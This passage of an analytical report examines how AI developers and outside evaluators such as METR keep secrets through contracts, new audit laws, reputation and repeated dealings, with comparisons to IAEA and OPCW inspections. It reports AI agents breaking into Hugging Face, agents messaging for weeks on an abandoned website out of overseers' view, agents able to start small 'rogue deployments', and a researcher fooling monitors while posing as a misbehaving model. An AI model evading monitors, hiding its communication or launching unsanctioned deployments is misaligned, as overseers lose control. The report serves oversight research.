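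In San Francisco the developer can have the evaluator's bank account seized, and a judge can jail an employee who ignores an injunction. In London the American judgment has no direct effect, so the developer has to bring a new action in an English court, which treats the judgment as a debt but first checks whether the California court had jurisdiction. In Beijing the developer also needs a local court's help, and the United States and China have no treaty on enforcing each other's judgments. Chinese courts have enforced some American money judgments since 2017 on the basis of reciprocity, but they can refuse if they find that a judgment conflicts with Chinese sovereignty or the public interest.

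Injunctions are even harder to enforce abroad than awards of damages, because courts have traditionally enforced only final foreign judgments for money. The developer would usually need a new injunction from a local judge when it has the least time to get one.

A contract's choice-of-law clause determines which state's or country's law governs the agreement. A forum-selection clause determines which court hears a dispute, and the evaluator normally accepts that court's jurisdiction by signing. An arbitration clause sends the dispute to private arbitrators instead of a court.

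The choice of law does the least to secure payment. A judge in London can apply California law if the contract calls for it, but a California judge applying California law still can't seize a bank account in London. Agreeing to a particular court is more useful, because it removes one of the main objections to enforcing that court's judgment elsewhere.

Arbitration helps most across borders. More than 170 countries, including the United States, Britain and China, have joined the New York Convention of 1958. It requires their courts to enforce foreign arbitral awards, with limited exceptions for problems such as an invalid agreement, an unfair procedure or a conflict with public policy. No treaty of comparable reach covers court judgments. Arbitration hearings are also usually private, so the developer doesn't have to discuss its secret in open court.

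But arbitrators can't jail anyone, and they have no power over a rival that never agreed to arbitrate. Their emergency orders are also harder to enforce abroad than their final awards, so contracts often let either side ask a court for an urgent injunction. An award, like a court judgment, is worth little if the evaluator has no money, and an evaluator that is part of a government may have sovereign immunity. A developer worried about leaks would do better to choose an evaluator with assets and staff in a country whose courts it trusts than to keep refining the wording of the NDA.

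### A threat that nobody seems to have carried out

No AI developer is publicly known to have sued an outside evaluator for breaking a promise of secrecy. The reported suits over AI secrets involve former employees, competitors and business partners. In one suit, Scale AI, which supplies training data, accused a former employee of taking more than 100 confidential documents to a competitor (Axios, *Scale AI sues rival "unicorn" Mercor*, 2025).

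This could mean that evaluators keep their promises, or that disputes end out of public view, in a lawyer's letter or private arbitration. A developer with a complaint can also stop inviting the evaluator, which is cheaper than suing and attracts less attention.

The threat of a lawsuit affects behaviour even if nobody sues, partly because defending one is expensive even for the winner. After the xAI case, OpenAI sought to recover more than $1 million in legal expenses, according to AInauten's *OpenAI's Feud With xAI Carries On as Apple Secrets Fight Revs Up*. A bill of that size could cripple a small nonprofit that had done nothing wrong, so its director will often cut an arguably confidential sentence rather than risk the organisation's survival. The threat therefore probably works better on careful, established organisations with lawyers than on a thief who plans to leave the country.

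Developers can punish their own staff without going to court. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called a breach of trust, after an investigation found that they had violated policies on sensitive information. One of them, Tomek Korbak, wrote that OpenAI told him it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, which was investigating the Hugging Face incident. He replied that talking to METR was his job, as Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI denies that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out. Whoever is right, the firings give employees at other developers a reason to tell evaluators less, and evaluators depend on employees to explain what the evaluators are seeing.

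### When the researcher is the one at risk

Uninvited researchers face a different problem, because the terms of service on public models can forbid their research. In a 2024 post, *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues found such prohibitions in the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta and Midjourney. A researcher who tries to make a model produce forbidden answers could lose an account they need for other work, often with no formal way to appeal.

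They could also face a lawsuit. Longpre and colleagues worry about two federal statutes. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids access to a computer without authorisation, and Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids breaking technical locks on copyrighted works. The first has become less threatening since *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), in which the Supreme Court held that someone entitled to information doesn't violate the act merely by obtaining it for an improper purpose. The Court did not fully settle when breaching contractual terms makes access unauthorised.

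Companies have since tried similar legal theories against each other. OpenEvidence, which makes an AI tool for doctors, sued a competitor, Pathway Medical, for allegedly using stolen medical credentials and crafted prompts to extract the tool's hidden instructions. Bloomberg Law's *Trade Secrets Law Is Awkward Fit in AI Prompt-Hacking Lawsuit* notes that the claims included computer fraud and breach of contract, and that trade-secret law permits reverse engineering. Safety researchers write similar prompts, though they don't need stolen credentials. That permission may not help a researcher who has accepted terms of service. Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* makes this point about customers who copy a model's outputs in bulk. A court could see them as parties breaking a contract rather than strangers taking apart a product.

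Longpre and colleagues proposed two voluntary promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue people for good-faith research that follows its rules for disclosing vulnerabilities. Under a technical safe harbour, it would not suspend their accounts either. The second is harder to design because a researcher probing for bomb-making instructions looks much like someone who wants to make a bomb. The company might have to approve the research beforehand, or let an independent body review a suspension afterwards. Without some protection, the bans in terms of service mostly discourage honest researchers, since criminals don't mind breaking them.

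Adoption has been partial. Cohere, a Canadian developer, permitted deliberate stress testing of its models without making an explicit legal promise. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to research on model vulnerabilities and academic safety research after seeing an early draft of the proposal. But the researchers reviewed seven leading developers and found that none gave comprehensive protection. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) repeated this finding a year later. In October 2024, the US Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption from Section 1201 for this kind of research.

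The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI contains a fuller safe harbour. Developers that sign its safety chapter promise to give qualified outside evaluators free access to their riskiest models after release, including versions with few safeguards. They also promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators who test and publish responsibly, and not to delay publication for more than 30 business days except in unusual circumstances. OpenAI's published contract terms set no deadline. The code's promises cover only models already on the market, so they don't help someone who wants to publish a warning before launch.

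### Laws that require access or an audit

Legislators have started to require some of what evaluators could previously get only by contract.

| Measure | What it does for outsiders | Penalty for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Signatories commit to outside evaluation before release, with exceptions, and to access afterwards | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching the Act |
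| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Large developers must describe their use of outside evaluators | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers must publish safety frameworks, but need not hire an auditor | Up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois's SB 315, audits from January 2028 | Large developers must hire an independent auditor every year | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation |
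| White House accord, September 2026 | Six companies promise to hire outside auditors | None announced |

The European rules go furthest on access to the model itself. Signing the EU's code is voluntary, and Meta refused in 2025. A company that signs can still skip outside evaluation if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it searched for qualified evaluators and found none. But the AI Act, which the code is based on, is binding. It lets the European Commission evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and demand the access it needs. A company that refuses is in dispute with a regulator, which has more power than a nonprofit with an NDA.

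California and New York rely mainly on disclosure. Under California's SB 53, a large developer must publish how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and report how far outside evaluators were involved with each new model. It could comply by truthfully reporting that no outsider was involved. Supporters call this approach "trust but verify". Singer, Bateman and colleagues nevertheless conclude in *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, that California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating models. The law firm Cooley, in its briefing *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), contrasts these laws with Illinois's new law, which adds outside verification.

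Illinois is the first US state to require an independent audit of the largest AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The requirement applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models above a set amount of computing power. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer must give the auditor access to everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the safety documents it publishes. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result.

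The developer keeps many of its contractual controls. It can make the auditor read documents on its premises, forbid copying, restrict note-taking and impose confidentiality. It must publish the audit report within 30 days, but it can redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as secrecy allows. The copy it sends to the state's attorney general is also redacted.

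The audit is also narrower than an evaluation. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, which includes following its own safety framework. The law lists the topics a framework must cover but sets few standards for its conclusions, so a developer could pass by following a weak framework. The auditor has no explicit right to test an unreleased model.

Enforcement is modest. A first fine of $1 million is 0.2% of the smallest annual revenue at which the duty applies. Only the attorney general can sue, so an auditor who is refused a document has to report the problem and rely on the state to act. The ban on materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a developer's models may matter more to evaluators, though it exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith. On its face, the ban covers private assurances to an evaluator as well as public ones,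 which would give the developer a legal reason to make sure they are true.

The act's whistleblower protections are less useful to evaluators. They cover employees who work on critical safety incidents when they disclose information to state or federal authorities or to certain people inside the company. A conversation like the one Korbak describes would seem to fall outside these protections, because an outside evaluator is neither an employee nor an authority.

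It is also unclear who will do the audits. Illinois has required an audit by a profession that doesn't yet exist, according to Bramwell's column *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026). California is trying to create one through AB 1405, which became law in September 2026. It requires a public registry of AI auditors by 2029, after which only registered auditors may sell the audits it covers. They can't negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it, and the state can remove them from the registry for misconduct, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A companion law, SB 813, starts work on standards for organisations that verify AI systems. Virginia has ordered a study of licensing, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. None of this guarantees enough qualified auditors by January 2028,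 when the first Illinois audits are due, and many of the people who understand the models best work for the developers.

Under the White House accord, auditors are due much sooner. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have each agreed to hire one by 31 December 2026, to have minimum internal controls in place a month later, and to aim for a board committee to review their compliance by the same date. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor and agreeing on the scope later.

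President Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way to enforce it. A company that publicly promises an audit and doesn't deliver it could in principle face a deceptive-practice claim from the Federal Trade Commission, which has pursued companies for breaking their privacy promises. But Trump left the commission out when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI.

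## How much of the trust rests on reputation and repeated dealings?

No developer is publicly known to have sued an evaluator, yet developers keep giving evaluators access to their unreleased models, and the evaluators seem to keep the developers' secrets. This is probably largely because both sides expect to deal with each other again. Merchants and manufacturers relied on the same expectation long before AI existed, and researchers have studied when it is enough to sustain trust.

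### Business without lawyers

For *Non-Contractual Relations in Business* (1963), the law professor Stewart Macaulay interviewed 68 businessmen and lawyers from 43 companies and six law firms, mostly in Wisconsin. He found that companies described what they were buying fairly carefully but often ignored what would happen if the deal went wrong. One purchasing agent told him, "One doesn't run to lawyers if he wants to stay in business." All ten purchasing agents he asked about cancelling orders expected to be free to cancel if they paid the seller's main expenses, although the seller would usually have had a legal right to its lost profit too.

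Macaulay called this a preliminary study, and his sample wasn't random. He also found that companies turned to detailed contracts and legal threats when the stakes seemed high enough to justify them, or when the relationship was already over. In the *Stone Soup Mini-Course*, a series on the dispute resolution blog Indisputably, he writes that later studies of manufacturers and their suppliers largely support him, and that one critic, Matthew Braham, misunderstood his argument.

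His businessmen could detect and trace a breach more easily than AI developers can. A manufacturer that receives bad steel soon notices and knows who sent it, while a developer whose secret reaches a competitor may never find out, or may suspect the wrong person.

The economist Lester Telser worked out the logic behind this behaviour in *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements* (1980). In a self-enforcing agreement, which no court or other outsider enforces, a party stops cooperating if and only if its immediate gain from stopping exceeds the expected present value of its gains from continuing. Such an agreement can't have a known last day, because on that day neither side would have anything left to lose and both would cheat. Knowing this, they would have no reason to behave well the day before either, and so on back to the first day. An evaluator hired for a single project is much closer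 to having nothing to lose than one that expects to test every new model for years.

Telser's parties punish each other only by ending the relationship. In *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade* (1989), the economic historian Avner Greif argued that the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants who worked around the Mediterranean in the eleventh century, punished cheats together. A merchant in Egypt might send goods to an agent in Sicily, who could easily sell them and keep the money. Greif concluded from the traders' letters that merchants hired agents from within the group, and that if an agent cheated one of them, the rest stopped hiring him too. An agent who cheated one merchant therefore risked his income from the whole group.

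This assumes that news of cheating spreads and that merchants who lost nothing have a reason to join the boycott. Greif argued that they do, because an agent whom everyone else shuns has little left to lose and is more likely to cheat the next merchant who hires him. Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie dispute the evidence. They reread the letters for *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital* (2012) and found little sign of group-wide boycotts, but found traders using courts. Greif rejects their reading.

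In *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (1990), the economists Paul Milgrom, Douglass North and Barry Weingast asked how merchants could trust strangers at the fairs of Champagne, in medieval France, where the same two people might never trade again. In their model, a merchant pays a private judge a small fee before each deal to learn whether the other merchant has an unpaid judgment against him. If the other merchant then cheats, the victim can complain to the judge, who can award damages but has no power to collect them. A cheat who doesn't pay goes on the record, and future partners who check it won't deal honestly with him, so he pays as long as his future trade is worth more than the damages.

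The model works only if checking records is cheap, merchants trade often enough to care about their own records, and the judge earns more from honest fees than from bribes. It shows that such a system could work, but not that the fairs used one. Edwards and Ogilvie dispute the history here too, because the rulers of Champagne ran public courts that could use force. Reputation and courts may have worked together in both cases, so the medieval examples are weaker evidence that reputation alone is enough.

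### When keeping a secret pays

Suppose an evaluator has one chance to break its promise to a developer, for example by selling a secret, and would gain G by doing so. The relationship is worth v a year to the evaluator, beyond what it could earn or achieve without that developer. The evaluator values a dollar next year at δ dollars today, where the discount factor δ is a little below one. Next year's v is then worth δv today, the following year's is worth δ²v, and so on, for a total of δv/(1−δ).

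An evaluator that keeps its promise gets all of this. One that breaks it gains G, but with probability p the developer finds out. The relationship then ends, and with probability q the developer also collects damages, D. An evaluator that cares only about its own gain keeps the promise when

G ≤ p[δv/(1−δ) + qD]

As a hypothetical example, if v is $2 million and δ is 0.9, the future relationship is worth 0.9 × 2 / 0.1, or $18 million. If the chance of detection is 0.8, the threat of losing that relationship deters breaches that would gain up to $14.4 million, without help from a court. If a detected breach also carries an even chance of having to pay $20 million in damages, the limit rises to $22.4 million.

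These limits are sensitive to the assumptions.

| What changes | Largest gain the evaluator would turn down |
|---|---|
| Nothing; no courts | $14.4 million |
| A court has an even chance of collecting $20 million | $22.4 million |
| The same court, but the evaluator has only $4 million | $16 million |
| No courts, and the chance of detection falls to 0.2 | $3.6 million |
| No courts, and each year there is a 20% chance that the relationship ends for some other reason | $4.1 million |
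| No courts, and this is the last project | Nothing |

The weights of a leading model could be worth $1 billion to a buyer. To protect a secret of that value without courts, at the original chance of detection, the relationship would have to be worth about $139 million a year to the evaluator, and few evaluators could have a relationship worth that much with anyone. Reputation can plausibly protect a launch date or an embarrassing test result, but not the weights, which is one more reason for a developer to keep them on its own servers.

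The formula also treats the evaluator as one person. An organisation may have $18 million at stake, but a single employee who sells a secret mainly risks her job. If that job is worth $200,000 a year more to her than the next best one, the same formula implies that the risk of losing it deters her only from sales that would earn her up to $1.44 million. Her employer has to guard against larger offers by choosing staff carefully and limiting what each can see.

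The condition assumes a single temptation, but it would be the same if an identical offer arrived every year. It also assumes that a detected breach ends the relationship, which is less certain. A developer might forgive a careless remark from an evaluator it needs. But other developers might also drop the evaluator, as in the boycott Greif describes. If five developers were each worth $2 million a year to the evaluator and all of them left, reputation would deter breaches that gained it up to $72 million. Competitors who agreed on such a boycott could face antitrust liability, but each can decide independently not to invite an evaluator that has leaked.

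Many evaluators also care about more than money. METR's staff could probably earn more elsewhere, so an offer of cash may not tempt them much. But a group that exists to warn the public about AI is tempted to break an NDA when it finds something alarming. The threat of losing access also deters that kind of breach.

### The Frontier Risk Report pilot

The best evidence on how repeated dealings affect an evaluator comes from a pilot that METR ran in early 2026. Earlier evaluations usually examined one model around its launch. The pilot assessed whole companies, including the models they used internally. METR designed it to be repeated regularly and tentatively planned another round for late 2026.

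Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the assessment, which covered the four weeks from 16 February to 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's raw reasoning, and provided non-public information about what its models could do, how it used and monitored AI internally, and how fast progress was going. METR then wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which of their non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote a joint public report. It runs to more than 300 pages, according to Neal & Leroy (2026), a law firm that helped METR negotiate the agreements.

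METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have made it highly robust against efforts to find it and shut it down. METR expected robust ones to become much more plausible within months. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says deep access let METR state this limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed.

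The companies had no right to approve the joint report. METR called this a meaningful improvement on its earlier arrangements but warned that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

Any company could leave the exercise silently until it approved the use of its non-public information. Suppose six companies had joined, and two had read their private reports, disliked them and left. The public would see a report on four companies and could not tell that the worst two were missing. Nothing in METR's summary suggests that this happened, but the terms would have hidden it if it had. The terms also meant that a company could leave without harming its reputation among outsiders, who wouldn't know it had joined.

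The companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction in the report only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgement it admits was subjective. The companies removed a number of details that supported METR's main claims, yet the report still opened with a statement that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to the conclusions. That statement may be accurate, but readers still have less evidence than METR had.

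METR wrote with unusual frankness that its work relies on strong working relationships with companies, and that this affected both the design of the pilot and individual decisions during it. The results included the silent exit and a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions. METR also sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies.

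Leaving out a claim you can't defend is ordinary editing, but the missing comparisons between companies are a greater loss. A regulator would want to know which of the four companies had the weakest monitoring, and a ranking would have given the company in last place a reason to improve. But a company that expected to come last could have left the pilot, so METR may have had to choose between a report without rankings and a report on fewer companies. METR stands by its conclusions and wants clearer standards for what companies must disclose next time.

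Good relations also produced some of the evidence most critical of Anthropic. An Anthropic employee proposed that a METR researcher spend three weeks inside the company attacking the systems that monitor its AI agents. Posing as a misbehaving model, the researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. METR added that monitors reading the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the attacks almost immediately, so a current model would find such attacks very hard to carry out. Anthropic let METR publish both findings. It would never have given an outsider it didn't trust the chance to embarrass it like this.

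### What METR does to look trustworthy

An evaluator can make its promise of secrecy more believable by spending money and effort on it in advance, and METR has done a good deal of this. Besides using codenames and levels of secrecy, METR checks the backgrounds of new staff and trains each of them individually, with mock questioning in which someone presses them for sensitive information. Its policy also covers slips that an honest person could easily make. For example, the name of a calendar event may appear on a screen outside a meeting room, saying "we don't have access to that model" lets people work out which models METR does have, and a bet on a public prediction market could reveal confidential information.

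METR's staff use the codenames even when both people in a conversation know which model they mean, and they call the developer of "playful-panda" the "playful-panda lab". Only the researchers working on an evaluation can generate or read the model's answers, and each evaluation has its own private copy of the analysis code. METR logs slips and near misses and reviews them.

These measures reduce accidental leaks, limit what a dishonest employee could sell, and make such an employee more likely to be caught. If only three people have seen a model's answers and the answers turn up at a competitor, the developer has a short list of suspects. METR would have less reason to make all this effort if it planned to cheat once and disappear, so the effort is some evidence that it expects to stay in business. It is weaker evidence that the measures work, because the description of them comes from METR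 itself.

The same policy limits what METR's staff can tell the public. They may comment on a developer only if public information fully supports the comment. Except in official communications, they should also avoid broad statements, such as that no developer is close to doing a certain task. This second rule is sensible because listeners would guess that the speaker had seen unreleased models. But the policy also means that some of the best-informed people outside the companies have to speak as if they knew only what is public.

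### The OpenAI dismissals

News broke on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. Balesni also worked on the investigation, and Wang was a program manager on the safety team.

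OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct by all three, including several clear violations of its policies on handling information. It gave no details and did not link the firings to METR or to the Hugging Face incident.

The researchers gave their side a week later in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the groups that oversee safety at the company. Korbak added in a social media post linking to the letter that OpenAI had cited the way he communicated with METR as its reason, but only verbally. According to the letter, OpenAI was still developing its policies for the investigation while it was under way, and Korbak made every effort to follow them as they stood. Balesni had been working with people at other companies on keeping AI models easy to monitor. He says he checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing anything.

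Wang's case has no obvious connection to evaluators. OpenAI had given her access to an executive's email for recruiting. She says she asked the IT department to remove that access when she no longer needed it, but the department did not. She later opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes. All three deny leaking information about OpenAI's Astra model to the news site The Information. According to Chan, Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

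Outsiders can't tell who is right, because the researchers have an obvious interest in their version and OpenAI may have good reasons not to discuss its former staff in public. If OpenAI is right, it detected a breach and ended the relationship, as any developer must to make its secrecy rules credible. If the researchers are right, OpenAI punished people for contacts their jobs required.

The Champagne model helps explain why the uncertainty is harmful in itself. The judge in that model finds out what happened and puts it on a record that everyone can consult, so an honest merchant knows what will ruin him. OpenAI judged its own case and published no findings, so its employees have to guess which contacts with evaluators are safe. Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI to set out clearly how its staff may work with outside safety organisations, which would help regardless of which side is right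 about the firings.

They also fear that OpenAI will use the firings to justify ending its work with METR or giving auditors much less access. On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised independent evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. On 22 October METR published the results of a project in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new weaknesses. OpenAI therefore didn't stop all cooperation or suppress an unwelcome result. But much of the work may have taken place before the firings, so the publication is weak evidence of what access METR will get next.

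### Who needs whom?

A commenter on METR's summary of the pilot argued that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluator." That is probably true of most evaluators. A small firm that tests models for a fee could lose most of its income if one or two developers stopped hiring it. The developer could hire another evaluator or publish only its own tests, since the law rarely requires more.

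METR is in a stronger position. It lives on donations and a small contract with the EU's AI Office, and in August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. It has worked with five large developers, so losing one would hurt but wouldn't close it. But METR can't use donations to buy access to unreleased models, which only the developers can supply. It also depends on developers for free use of their released models, which would be expensive to replace. For METR, v is mostly access.

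Developers need METR's credibility to varying degrees. OpenAI needed someone the public would believe after its agents broke into Hugging Face. A developer with a popular product and a year without incidents needs an evaluator less. Credibility is also scarce. If a company dropped METR while its main rivals kept giving METR access, people would ask why, and a new evaluator with a friendlier contract wouldn't reassure them.

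METR's terms have improved as it has become better known. It did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under NDAs that gave it no right to disclose its findings outside the companies, according to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*. METR also lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation. By 2026 it had published a joint report that the companies couldn't veto, and had staff working inside Anthropic.

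Economic theory offers one explanation for this pattern. In *The Time Structure of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, Ray (2002) proved that when one side can commit to the current deal and the other can break it, any efficient series of deals must eventually give the side that could cheat the best terms available to it. The promise of better terms later keeps that side honest now. A developer does something similar when it starts an evaluator on shallow access and deepens it after each project without a leak. The theory fits only loosely, because developers can break their promises too. The run of alarming incidents in 2026 would also have increased the pressure for outside scrutiny regardless.

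### Secrets and candour

Repeated dealings protect a developer's secrets fairly well, because a leak hurts the developer, which then has a strong motive to trace it and can punish the evaluator without anyone's help. They do less to keep evaluators candid. The public suffers when an evaluator softens a report, but it usually can't see what the evaluator left out and doesn't decide whether the evaluator is invited back.

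The prospect of future work can also discourage candour. In the earlier example, the evaluator's future with a developer is worth $18 million. If stating a finding bluntly lowered its chance of working with that developer again by ten percentage points, that would cost it $1.8 million on average. Softening the finding would hurt the evaluator only if readers found out. If the chance of that were 5%, the evaluator would have to stand to lose more than $36 million in donations and reputation on being found out before bluntness became the better financial choice. A more valuable relationship makes the evaluator less likely to leak but more tempted to soften its findings.

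METR has behaved better than this calculation would predict of a selfish evaluator. It has published harsh findings about companies it depends on, and it disclosed that relationships influenced its judgement when nobody could have forced it to. Donors who fund METR to be independent, and staff who joined because it is, reward it for candour. An evaluator without such donors would have less protection. Even METR can disclose only that it withheld material, and readers have to take its word that the material didn't matter much.

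Outsiders who signed no agreement can make up part of the difference. In a letter to Altman on 9 September 2026, US Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) cited a New York Times report that OpenAI had dictated the terms of METR and Redwood's investigation. He also wrote that, after the investigation ended, other researchers found nearly 20,000 posts by AI agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's and had communicated for weeks on an abandoned German website. Those researchers suggested that OpenAI had known about the site by June.

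Blumenthal asked whether OpenAI had denied the investigators anything they requested, and whether it had given them data about the German site. The researchers who found the posts had no access that OpenAI could take away, and they made it more likely that an omission by OpenAI would be discovered. Blumenthal used the episode to argue for mandatory independent audits, so OpenAI's narrow terms may reduce its control over who investigates next time.

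## Do states have equivalents of nondisclosure agreements and prepublication review?

Governments have long shown secrets to other governments and to international inspectors under secrecy rules that are fairly close to an NDA. The rules on reports resemble a developer's review of a draft, but they give the inspected side less power than OpenAI's published terms give OpenAI, because a state that could block an inspector's findings could hide a violation.

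### Classified information between allies

Suppose Britain's AI Security Institute finds that an unreleased model can break into a power grid's control systems, and the British government classifies the finding as SECRET. Britain can share it with the United States under an agreement on protecting classified information. The United States has signed such agreements with dozens of countries, often called General Security of Military Information Agreements, and NATO members share one.

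The two governments match their classification levels in advance, so American officials give the British document at least the protection they would give an American one marked SECRET. Only people with a security clearance and a need to know may read it, and they may use it only for the purpose Britain sent it for. They may not pass it to a third country without Britain's consent, a rule known as originator control. If the document goes missing, the Americans must tell Britain and investigate.

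An evaluator's lawyer would recognise most of these terms, but governments enforce them differently. If a British document leaked in the United States, Britain would normally rely on American criminal law to punish the leaker, and on the threat of sharing less next time, rather than sue the United States for damages. Britain gets some help from Executive Order 13526, issued in 2009, under which officials presume that leaking information a foreign government supplied in confidence would damage US national security.

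These agreements depend on the wider relationship between the states. In August 2019, during a dispute over trade and wartime labour, South Korea announced that it would end its intelligence-sharing agreement with Japan. It reversed the decision in November, hours before the agreement would have lapsed.

The United States and China have no publicly known agreement of this kind, though governments don't publish every arrangement they make. Since 2000, American law has forbidden the Pentagon to hold exchanges with China's military that would create a security risk by exposing certain advanced capabilities.

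Signing one would not solve the main problem. Originator control protects Britain against a third country that might get the document from Washington. It assumes that Washington itself is a safe recipient. An American developer that showed a model to Chinese government evaluators would worry mostly about the Chinese government, and a Chinese developer would have the same worry about the American government. Neither developer could see how the other country's government used the information.

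### How inspectors keep company secrets

Two international inspectorates work in countries that don't trust each other. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention. The United States and China belong to both.

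The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints the IAEA's model agreements. The standard agreement requires the agency to take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets, and bars it from passing what it learns to any other state, organisation or person. The agency can give specific information to its governing board and to staff who need it, but only as far as its work requires. It must ask for as little information as possible. If a state considers a facility's design especially sensitive, inspectors read the documents on the state's premises and take no copies away, much as an auditor may have to under the new law in Illinois.

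States without nuclear weapons sign that standard agreement. The United States and China have separate ones, which cover only facilities they have offered for inspection. Both countries have an additional protocol in force, China since 2002 and the United States since 2009. The model protocol requires the IAEA to keep a "stringent regime" for protecting secrets, with rules for its staff and procedures for breaches. The agency's board approves and reviews this regime. Nuclear-armed states can choose which of the model's measures to accept.

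The chemical weapons rules are more detailed. OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* is part of the convention, so it binds every member state. Information is confidential if the state that supplied it labels it confidential, or if the organisation's Director-General thinks a leak could cause damage. This definition is about as broad as OpenAI's, but OPCW's *Policy on Confidentiality* (2017) forbids states to use the label to conceal a violation. OpenAI's published excerpts contain no such limit.

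The policy sets three levels of secrecy. Process diagrams and customer lists can fall into the highest, "OPCW Highly Protected". Governments that receive confidential information from the OPCW must generally protect it at least as well as their own comparable secrets, and must explain on request how they handle it. The United States and China have therefore already agreed to match levels of secrecy, though only for information from the OPCW.

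OPCW staff sign individual secrecy agreements that last for their employment and five years afterwards, and the annex also forbids them to reveal confidential information after they leave, with no end date. One of OpenAI's excerpts, by comparison, sets a two-year limit. A state gets 30 days' notice before an OPCW employee is cleared to see confidential information about it. Inspectors may not record unrelated secrets they notice. The policy also covers dust, because a chemist could learn something about a factory's process from residue on a boot, so inspectors may have to change their clothes or leave equipment behind.

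A company has less control under these systems than under an NDA. An AI developer that signs an NDA decides for itself what to hand over, but under these systems the inspectorate deals with the company's government rather than with the company. A rule of the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, requires a company that wants to protect sensitive information in documents that may go to the IAEA to request protection and give its reasons. The NRC then weighs the company's competitive position against the country's promise to cooperate with the IAEA.

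### What happens after a leak

If a state alleges a leak from the OPCW, the Director-General must investigate. He can suspend a suspect or cut off their access to files during the investigation. He reports to the state that complained, and if the report doesn't satisfy it, the state can take the case to the Confidentiality Commission. The commission's members practise on invented cases, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement to the Twenty-Sixth Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2024).

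The penalties fall on individuals. The Director-General can discipline current staff. He can censure former staff, bar them from working for the OPCW again and take away financial entitlements, such as those in the provident fund. For a serious breach that caused damage, he can also waive the person's immunity so that a national court can hear the case. The organisation is not liable for leaks by its staff, whereas a developer with an NDA can sue the evaluator's organisation. The IAEA's standard agreement leaves liability more open, since most claims for damage are settled under international law.

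The weakness is in the last step, because member states have to help punish a leaker only "to the extent possible". Suppose an inspector gives a company's secret to his own country's intelligence service and then goes home. The OPCW can waive his immunity, but the courts that could jail him belong to the government that benefited. Without a prosecution, he would mainly lose his career and part of his savings, and the intelligence service could easily compensate him for both.

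The OPCW's best-known leak had a different motive. In April 2018 an attack killed dozens of people in the Syrian town of Douma, and in March 2019 the OPCW concluded that someone had probably used a toxic chemical containing chlorine. Two months later an internal engineering assessment appeared on the website of a group of academics. It suggested that someone had placed two gas cylinders by hand rather than dropped them from aircraft. The Director-General opened an investigation into the leak in July, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020).

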